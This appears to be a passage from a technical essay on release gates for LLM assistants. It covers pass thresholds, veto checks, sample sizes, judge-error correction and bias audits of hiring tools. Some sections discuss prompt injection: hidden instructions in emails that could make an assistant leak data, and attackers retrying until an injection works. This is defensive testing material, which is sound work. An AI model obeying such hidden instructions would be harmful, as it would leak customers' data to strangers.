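The other measures were unlikely to affect a verdict. Maiorano set the threshold for task success at 80%, well below the assistant's normal score of 92–95%, to avoid blocking builds unnecessarily. In the last run the assistant failed 2 of 133 questions, but the gate would have promoted it even with 26 failures. Choosing a threshold is a common difficulty, and the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers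 guidance on it. A company could reduce the problem by combining a fixed minimum with a comparison to the version already in use. A jump from 2 failures to 26 would then block the release even though the score was still above the minimum.

The safety score needs even more caution. The gate rejects a build only if more than a third of the safety tests fail, holds it if the score is between 66.5% and 95%, and promotes it if one test in twenty fails, whatever that test was about. The relevant questions ranged from attempts to extract personal data to requirements about tone, so a leak could count the same as a rude reply. The score was also 97% in every run with 59 questions and 96% in every run with 106, across many different builds. Perhaps the same few tests failed every time, but a score that stays the same when the assistant changes can't help much in choosing between builds.

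Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual answers with those of a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The verdicts matched on 38 answers, or 63.3%. If the gate and the judge had each accepted answers at random, at the same rates as they actually did, the expected match would be 57.8%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (63.3 − 57.8) / (100 − 57.8), or about 0.13.

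Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the gate rejected 16 answers for being slow and the judge, which saw only the text, could not assess speed. More worryingly, the judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented features and replies that stopped partway through. Two human evaluators were more lenient, and the published agreement rates imply that they rejected 6 and 4 of the 40. If those 40 answers were typical, the assistant's average task success would have been between 76% and 88% instead of 98%, so it may have missed the 80% threshold.

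*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) followed the same assistant for about three months. The limit on response time had risen from 15 to 25 seconds as the question bank grew. The rule had also changed so that only a pass rate below 60% led to a rollback. A build like the first two, with perfect task success but half its citations missing, would now get a hold. In 83 runs, this gate produced 29 holds and no rollbacks.

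The follow-up also tested the assistant with simulated customers, played by a language model, who had a goal and several turns to achieve it. In one scenario, the customer asks which option has the highest score and then tells the assistant to apply it. The assistant names the right option, which would pass a test of the first answer alone, but then only explains where to find the settings.

Under a similar set of rules, 21 runs of the simulation gave one promotion, 13 holds and seven rollbacks. A good result on the question bank did not predict a good result in the simulation. No one has checked the simulation's model judge against human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain. The single promotion is also doubtful, because the team ran the simulation nine times that day and only the last run reached the 70% pass rate the gate required. The team may have fixed something between runs, but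 a noisy test will also pass by luck if it is run often enough.

Both studies cover one company's assistant, and the developer wrote the questions. They are good evidence that a small team can run an automated gate cheaply, but they only weakly support the claim that the gate kept bad builds from reaching customers.

### Weighted scores and vetoes

A gate can also combine its measures into one score. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) uses up to six: task completion, policy compliance, faithfulness to sources, search quality, cost and speed. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the score is their weighted average. The weights depend on the company's priorities. For example, policy compliance has a weight of 0.25 in a "risk-first" setting and 0.15 in a speed-first one, where speed has a weight of 0.30.

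Test scores can help a company choose between acceptable systems, and the newest model is not always the best choice. In one comparison on financial questions that prioritized speed, gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.81 and the newer gpt-5.2 scored 0.71. With the same prompt, gpt-5.2 was less faithful to its sources and took more than twice as long.

But a weighted average lets any measure compensate for any other. Under the speed-first weights, an assistant that broke policy in every trial and scored 0.95 on everything else would also get 0.81. Smaller failures are even easier to miss. If policy compliance falls by two percentage points because the assistant has started leaking data, a one-point gain in the speed score exactly offsets the drop. Averaging can also hide failures in marketing assistants. In the two runs that Maiorano's earlier gate rejected, the four percentage scores averaged 87%.

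The readiness harness avoids this by failing any build that breaks the policy rules, whatever its total score. Maiorano tested the gate with deliberately damaged prompts on customer-support and IT tickets. Removing the main safety rules raised the share of customer-support tickets sent to the right department by 7 percentage points, but policy compliance fell by 97 points, to zero. The gate rejected this prompt and the three other damaged versions.

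Maiorano tested no harmless changes, however, so the gate may reject too much. One of the rejected prompts lowered policy compliance by only two points, or about one ticket in 60, which could easily be chance. But a new prompt that Maiorano wrote as an ordinary revision lowered compliance by about eight points on both sets of tickets, as much as one of the damaged prompts did. Maiorano discusses the revision's speed and accuracy but seems to overlook this fall, even though compliance has its own column in the results.

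Missing data creates another problem for averages. When a measure is unavailable, the readiness harness leaves it out of the average and reports the gap beside the score. If the policy checker crashes on a build with poor compliance, the build's score therefore goes up. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design from an Italian consulting firm, for systems that answer questions using a client's documents. In that design, missing evidence can lead to manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to promotion.

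In this design, the client sets each measure to observe, review or block. A fixed list of critical checks, including leaked personal data, exposed secrets and prompt injection, blocks a release even if someone has set one to observe by mistake. A model judge can block a release only after the firm has compared it with human graders on material like the client's. These rules seem better than a weighted score for a high-risk system, although results from a small test suite remain imprecise. Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose true pass rate was five percentage points worse. A simple comparison of scores promoted 29–42% of them, depending on the size of the suite, and the firm's stricter statistical comparison still promoted 22–35%.

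Even a single measure can hide a failure if it averages results over many tasks. Suppose a new prompt fixes six tasks and breaks three, raising the email assistant's score from 90 to 93 out of 100. The score would rise even if the three broken tasks were the ones that checked the refund limit. *AgentDevel* (2026), which describes a way to improve agents through successive releases, therefore has the gate examine the tasks that flip from pass to fail as well as the totals.

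Failing a check should be enough to veto a release when no amount of quality elsewhere would make up for the failure, especially if the company can't undo the harm. Veto checks also have to be reliable. If a gate has 20 of them and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will block about 18% of good releases, and staff will soon learn to override it. It's better to have a few veto checks that rely on code and records wherever possible.

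For the email assistant, these could cover sending one customer's data to another, promising a refund above the cap, and sending a message through an account it has no permission to use. Tone, speed and cost can go into a weighted score. If one trial in 500 sends an invoice to a stranger, an employee should read the log before anyone runs the test again. The grader may be at fault, but a clean second run wouldn't show that, because a leak that happens once in 500 trials usually won't happen on the next attempt.

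## How many tests a release decision needs

Suppose the email assistant passes 48 of 50 tasks and the gate's threshold is 90%. Its score of 96% is above the threshold, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The company cares about the assistant's success rate on all the emails it might receive, and 50 tasks give only an estimate of that rate. The likely error depends mainly on the number of tasks, so the company can work out before a test whether the result could show that the assistant meets the threshold.

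### The error in a pass rate

The usual measure of this error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of independent tasks. For 48 passes in 50 tasks, it is 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score and justifies the formula by assuming a large number of questions.

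With 50 tasks the formula gives an interval from 91% to 101%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system passes every task, the interval shrinks to zero width, even if there were only three tasks.

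Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

With 48 passes out of 50, the Wilson interval for the assistant's success rate runs from 87% to 99%. The assistant may well be good enough, but this result doesn't show that its success rate is above 90%. Passing all 50 would have shown that, since the interval would then start at 93%.

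### What a clean run shows

Some failures are bad enough that the company wants to see none at all. Say the assistant completes n independent trials without sending anyone's data to a stranger. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

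When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Sixty trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, and 300 support a claim that it is below 1%.

These are weak claims for an agent that writes to customers. If the assistant sends 10,000 emails a month (an invented figure), a leak rate just under 1% means nearly 100 leaks a month. An assistant that leaks once in 500 emails would complete 60 trials without a leak 89% of the time. The company would need 1,500 clean trials to support a claim that leaks are rarer than one in 500. This is another reason to limit which records the assistant can open.

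### Rules that tolerate some failures

Some gates allow a few failures. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), which announces a free testing tool for agents, gives the example policy "this action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs". The tool's default is 100%, according to Microsoft's *pytest Integration*. How strict an 80% rule is depends on the number of runs. An agent that is safe 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing with 10 runs, but a 2% chance with 100.

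| Safe runs required | Chance of passing if safe 70% of the time | If safe 80% | If safe 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 of 10** | 38% | 68% | 93% |
| **10 of 10** | 3% | 11% | 35% |
| **80 of 100** | 2% | 56% | Over 99% |
| **88 of 100** | Under 0.1% | 3% | 80% |

Requiring 10 safe runs out of 10 doesn't fix a test that is too short, because it rejects most agents that are safe 90% of the time. Even 10 safe runs support only the claim that an agent is safe at least 74% of the time. A company that wants good evidence from 100 runs that an agent is safe at least 80% of the time should require at least 88 safe runs, the lowest count that puts the lower end of the Wilson interval above 80%.

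*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that are compatible with both passing and failing. With 100 runs and an 80% requirement, a gate using the Wilson interval would pass an agent with 88 or more safe runs, fail one with 72 or fewer, and call anything in between inconclusive. This seems better than forcing a pass or fail, as long as the team doesn't respond by adding runs until the agent passes, because the usual interval assumes a number of runs fixed in advance.

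A sequential test allows early stopping without this problem. After each trial, software compares how well an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one fit the results so far, and it stops the test once one fits sufficiently better than the other. Suppose the company wants to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. A fixed test needs about 50 trials, while a sequential test can pass the agent after 18 trials without a failure. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78% in experiments with three kinds of agent.

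### Detecting a small regression

Comparing two versions takes many more trials than checking one against a fixed limit, because both scores contain error. Suppose the old version succeeds at a rate p₁ and the new one at p₂. The number of independent trials needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 77%, n is about 2,900. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the fall the company wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of trials. With 50 trials per version, the company could reliably detect only a fall from 80% to about 55% or lower. The small suites that Anthropic recommends therefore suit mainly new agents.

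Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. That is about right if the company already knows that the old version succeeds exactly 90% of the time, but if it has to measure both versions, it needs about 200 trials of each. Even at 100 trials per scenario, a suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj prices at $25,000–75,000 for complex agents on leading models.

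The company can reduce the number of tasks it needs by giving both versions the same ones. Some emails are hard for both versions, and comparing the results task by task removes this shared variation. With pass/fail scores, only tasks that one version passes and the other fails show a difference between them. If the new version breaks 5% of tasks and fixes 2%, about 600 tasks are enough to detect the three-point fall. If it breaks 10% and fixes 7%, the net fall is the same, but the company needs about 1,500 tasks. In an example with graded scores, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

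Flips also make it easy to check a small result by hand. In the earlier example, the new prompt fixed six tasks and broke three, raising the score from 90 to 93. If the prompt made no real difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about half the time. A split of eight to one would be much better evidence of a real difference.

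### Repeated and related tasks

Running each task several times reduces one kind of error, the random variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes ten identical runs of each of 12 agent configurations on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it deterministic, didn't remove the variation. A two-point improvement between single runs could therefore easily be noise.

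A power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of the 500-task benchmark (4,500 trials), and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 (18,000 trials). These runs would show whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but that wouldn't establish that it is better at programming in general.

Repeating the same tests can't show how the assistant would handle emails that aren't in the suite. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one agent passed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. Its average score was 87.2%. Treating the 250 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 points, but treating the 50 tasks as the sample gives about 9 points. The second figure is the right one for predicting performance on new tasks, because the four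 repeat runs of each task added almost no information.

Repeating tests is more informative when an agent's results vary more between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each, and the verdict changed between runs on 16 of them. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so a gate based on that score alone would have missed the instability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. A sensible approach is to run every task a few times, then use most of the remaining budget for new tasks.

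The new tasks also need to be different from one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 mathematics problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between sets. When they came from ten templates with ten variations each, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula for the loss of information is:

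effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per template, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a template, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Results on tasks from the same software project were much less similar, with a ρ of about 0.04.

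This matters for tests based on a single red-team finding. Suppose the company writes 60 emails with small variations on one hidden instruction, and the assistant resists all of them. If the variations were as similar as Qiu's templates, they would provide only as much information as between one and two independent tasks, and the rule of three would not justify claiming a failure rate below 5% for hidden instructions in general.

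### False alarms and acceptable margins

False alarms accumulate across ordinary comparisons as they do across veto checks. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even when the new version is exactly as good as the old one. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, so each has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Real regressions then become harder to detect. Finding the fall from 80% to 77% would take about 5,600 trials per version instead of 2,900.

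An alternative is to repeat only the check that failed, on fresh tasks, and act if it fails again. This requires less testing, but it can miss a real regression if the repeated check passes. Neither remedy should apply to a confirmed leak, because the results of the other 19 checks can't make it a false alarm.

Published model rankings have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analyses a public comparison of many models. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant, so a company that switches to a model ranked one place higher may gain nothing.

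A company that controls false alarms can still make the opposite error of treating "no significant difference" as proof that the new version is safe. Suppose the old version passes 80 of 100 independent trials and the new one passes 74 of 100 others. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 18 percentage points worse to 6 better. If the company blocked only significant regressions, it would promote this version, and it would promote bad versions more often if it ran fewer tests.

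A non-inferiority test requires the company to show that the new version is not much worse than the old one. The company decides in advance how large a fall in the success rate it will accept, then releases the new version only if the whole interval for the change lies above that limit. With a margin of three points, the version above would fail because the data can't rule out an 18-point fall. If both versions really succeed 80% of the time, the company needs about 2,800 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of passing. If it runs both versions on the same tasks and their results differ on 7% of them, it needs about 600 tasks.

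This is the better rule for a high-risk system, since a team can't get a release through by running a weak test. The margin should depend on what is being tested. A three-point margin might be reasonable for tone but far too large for leaked invoices. Even with a small margin, ten releases that are each two points worse than the last add up to a 20-point fall. The company can prevent this by also comparing each new version with one fixed older version.

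### Correcting for a model judge's mistakes

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly anyone looked for harms. The same advice applies to a test with no recorded failures.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations. By the rule of three, that result would suggest a defect rate below 3%, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. A model judge had flagged many problems of this kind, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220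 conversations, the judge flagged a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all.

When the judge's verdicts do reach the gate, the company can correct for its error rates. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. If the true share of bad replies is θ, the flagged share is:

flagged = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

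Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate of bad replies is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. In 1,000 replies, the judge would flag 32 of the 40 bad ones and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 good ones. So 48 of the 80 flagged replies are fine, and the judge misses eight bad ones.

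The company has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose the 8% came from 1,000 replies, and people had graded 100 good replies and 100 bad ones to measure the judge. The interval for the true rate would run from 0% to about 9%. With 1,000 good replies and 100 bad ones, it would narrow to about 1–7%. Good replies matter more here because they make up nearly all of the test, so a small error in estimating the judge's false-alarm rate has a large effect.

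According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge is little better than chance. The correction also fails for the ordering agent because its gate never flags anything, so the formula has nothing to correct.

Even an accurate judge's error rates must be the same on the full test as on the graded sample for the correction to work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to identify pairs of similar comments in scientific reviews. In the graded sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so correcting the results for such pairs relied on the plausible but untested assumption that the error rates were the same. The company makes a similar assumption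 if it measures its judge's error rates on replies from one language model and then uses the judge on replies from another whose mistakes are more fluently written. It should have people grade a new sample after switching models.

### Why these bounds don't cover attackers

Miller's framework treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a larger population of questions. This is a reasonable approximation for ordinary customers if the company samples its tasks from real email, but an attacker searches for an email that works. Three hundred trials on ordinary complaints without a leak support the claim that fewer than 1% of ordinary complaints cause one. They don't rule out a hidden instruction that causes a leak every time, because an ordinary sample would almost never include it.

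Attackers can also try again. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries it 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that is tolerable in ordinary use can therefore make failure almost certain against a persistent attacker.

Repeated trials are still useful for measuring a particular attack. If the company runs one known injection 300 times without a success, it can say that this injection works less than 1% of the time against this version of the assistant. That rate may no longer apply if the attacker changes even one sentence of the injection.

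## Measuring bias before release

A single pass rate can hide that a system works much worse for some people than for others. Suppose the email assistant correctly handles 98% of emails from most customers, but only 68% from the 10% of customers who write in a second language. Its overall score is still 95%. A gate can catch this only if somebody has scored the groups separately and decided how large a gap is acceptable. Hiring tools are the clearest example, because an employer can count who applied and who got through.

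### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

The simplest measures compare how often a tool selects people from each group:

- selection rate = people selected / people who applied
- impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines on employee selection, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a procedure disadvantages the group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule also compares only acceptance rates. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, even though it rejects women ten times as often as men.

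Selection rates ignore whether the applicants were qualified. Error rates take this into account:

- false-negative rate = qualified people rejected / all qualified people
- false-positive rate = unqualified people selected / all unqualified people

A tool has equal error rates if both figures are the same in every group. Calibration by group is about what a score means. If a tool gives some applicants a score of 0.7, then 70% of them should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to:

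P(qualified | score = s, group = g) = s, for every s and g

To measure error rates and calibration, the employer needs to know which applicants were qualified. It rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and if it uses managers' past ratings as a substitute, any bias in those ratings will also affect the measures.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups of 200 people apply. In group A, 100 are qualified, a base rate of 50%, and in group B, 40 are, a base rate of 20%. The tool selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group, so its error rates are equal across the groups.

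| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified people selected** | 80 of 100 | 32 of 40 |
| **Unqualified people selected** | 10 of 100 | 16 of 160 |
| **Share of those selected who are qualified** | 89% | 67% |
| **Selection rate** | 45% | 24% |

For a tool that only answers yes or no, calibration requires that the people selected be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. Here, a selected person from group A is much more likely to be qualified than one from group B. The employer could fix this by selecting only 4 unqualified people from group B, but then the false-positive rates would be 10% for group A and 2.5% for group B. The impact ratio is 0.53 before this fix and 0.40 after it, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule either way.

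The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group must equal the group's base rate, p. Let a be the average score of qualified people and b the average score of unqualified people. Then:

p = pa + (1 − p)b, so p = b / (1 − a + b)

For scores, equal error rates mean that a and b are the same in both groups, so the formula gives both groups the same p. If the base rates differ, calibration and equal error rates can't both hold unless the tool predicts perfectly (a = 1 and b = 0).

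The employer therefore has to choose a measure, and it should do so before it sees the results. A team that calculates every measure first can usually find one that it passes. Gerchick and colleagues mention a related danger, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most favourable figures. The choice should depend on which mistake does the most harm. For a tool that sorts emergency patients, the false-negative rate matters most because the worst error is to miss an urgent case. Calibration matters more when a loan officer reads the score as a probability of default. For a hiring screen, the impact ratio is a reasonable first measure because it doesn't rely on doubtful records of who was qualified.

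### A ratio that fails without being significant

Now suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 45 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the employer can use the overall selection rate, 105/400 or 26.25%:

z = (0.30 − 0.225) / √(0.2625 × 0.7375 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.7

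This difference isn't significant at the 5% level, which requires a z of at least 1.96. A tool that treated both groups identically would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.05. Three more selections from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

The gate should hold this release, since the data are compatible with a tool that selects one group barely half as often as the other. But rejecting it for good would be premature, because the tool isn't in use yet and the employer can run it on more past applications. If the true rates are 30% and 22.5%, about 540 applicants per group would give an 80% chance of a significant result. A stricter gate could require the whole interval for the ratio to be above 0.8. Even a tool that selects 30% of both groups would need about 735 applicants per group to have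 an 80% chance of passing.

While it collects this data, the employer should find out which criterion causes the gap. If the tool marks people down for a break in employment but predicts performance equally well without that rule, the employer should drop the rule even if the gap is not significant.

With large samples, a ratio test can pass a gap that is almost certainly real. If each group has 20,000 applicants and the selection rates are 30% and 27%, the ratio is 0.90, which passes. But z is about 6.6, and 600 fewer people are selected from the second group. A gate should therefore check both the size of a gap and the uncertainty around it.

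### Small intersecting groups

A tool can treat women and Black applicants acceptably on average and still treat Black women badly, so it's worth checking combinations of groups. But these combined groups quickly become tiny. A sample audit in the rules for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has 2,571 applicants, but only 17 are Native American women. The tool selects 7 of them, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%, so we can learn almost nothing from the audit about how the tool treats them.

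Comparing every group with the most successful one also makes a fair tool look biased. If every applicant in 14 groups of 100 has the same 30% chance of selection, the highest and lowest group rates will still differ by about 16 percentage points on average, and the lowest impact ratio will typically be around 0.6. An employer can simulate a fair tool with its own group sizes to see what ratios to expect by chance. It can also pool several years of data, if the tool hasn't changed, or use tests that don't depend on who happens to apply.

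### Changing only the name

One such test is to give a language model the same résumé several times and change only the name. Any systematic difference in the responses must come from the name, so the testers don't need to know whether the applicant is qualified. The company can also create as many test cases for a small group as it needs. For the email assistant, the company could sign the same complaint with different names and compare the refunds as well as the tone of the replies.

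If a model's decision changes when only the name in a profile changes, that isn't enough to show bias, because the model might have changed its answer anyway. The company should also run identical copies of the profile and check whether decisions change more often when the name does. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that can arise in this comparison. The team gave each synthetic profile six names, signalling White, Black and Hispanic men and women, and collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models. An early draft reported score gaps about 2.4 times as large as the random variation between runs. But the team had compared the spread of six scores with the difference between two. Six random scores spread about 2.25 times as widely as two do, so chance could account for most of the reported gap.

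After the correction, a small effect remained in four of the hiring tests, where names suggesting white men got the lowest scores. This effect was at most about a third of the standard deviation between identical runs. Names also signal social class, so the test can't isolate race. Although the benchmark is meant for agents, each decision was a single model call with no working tools. The benchmark does measure whether the model asks for more information about some groups before deciding the same case, which is a good test for agents.

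### When test results don't carry over

A model can pass a simple test for hiring bias and then fail when the prompt includes ordinary details about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that signalled different races or genders, and told the models not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9%, all favouring Black applicants over white ones.

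The effects of other changes would have been hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Reading the reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either one. Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias, since models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni group.

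These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the lesson still matters for a gate because a deployer's real prompt nearly always contains this sort of detail. Telling the model to be fair is also a weak fix. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese résumés, and that a fairness instruction didn't remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by editing the internal representations of race and gender in the models they tested, but a company that rents a model usually can't do this.

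General bias benchmarks are an even less reliable guide. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three standard tests of gender bias with three realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories, across seven models. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was also least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked the same models by several methods and got different rankings. This may be partly because models respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), prompts that resembled an evaluation produced fewer uses of "he" and more of "they".

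A company should run its paired test with real documents and the full prompt and output format it uses in production. A good score on a public benchmark isn't a substitute for this test.

### Languages, dialects and whole tasks

Customers can also get worse service because of the language they write in. The company can send the same requests in several languages and compare the quality of the answers and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. *HealMed* (2026) did this with 1,000 medical examples in nine languages. Across 14 models, average accuracy on the questions with fixed answers was 15 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in Zulu. The gap varied greatly by model, and the five proprietary models scored only 2–6 points lower in the group of languages with less training data than in the group of widely used ones. Refusals can also differ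 by language. GPT-4o refused 8 of 400 open questions in Zulu and none in English. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a small Mistral model refused 62% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Using machine translation to build these tests can distort the results. When medical experts corrected the translations for *HealMed*, scores in Zulu changed by an average of 5.8 points. The corrections lowered some scores and raised others. Models used as judges also need to be checked in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concluded that people still have to review their verdicts, especially on subtle harms.

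Differences within English can matter just as much. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested email agents on reworded requests. Asking questions in Indian English lowered the accuracy of answers about a mailbox by 3.9 points, and Singapore English lowered it by 2.6. Indirect phrasing lowered the success rate on one set of conversations by 22 points. A customer who writes "I was wondering whether anything could be done about the jacket" may therefore get worse service than one who asks directly for a refund.

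A company testing an agent should measure the outcome of the whole task, because small misunderstandings can add up over several messages. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed 50.6% of tasks for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tests only with simulated customers may therefore miss some of the gap.

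Whole-task results can change which model a company should choose. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models on computer tasks with requests adapted to different kinds of users. The average completion score fell from 0.69 for the original requests to 0.50 for expert users and 0.40 for older users. Gemini was near the top on the original requests but seventh on those from older users. The personas were simulated, so the exact figures may not hold for real people. For the email assistant, useful outcomes to measure would include whether each customer got the refund they were owed and how many messages it took.

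### What New York City's bias audits have achieved

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions, but only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

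The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor can leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish its size and rate. The requirement doesn't cover age or disability. The law is a disclosure rule rather than a release gate, because it sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance confirms that a bad result doesn't by itself require any action under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

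If a tool produces scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells such audits. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the top ten candidates all come from one group. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview nobody from the other group.

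*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Even the better results were doubtful, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if those applicants resembled the known ones. Some audits used invented test data, and at least one of these generated its scores with a random number function, so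 its results provide no information about the tool.

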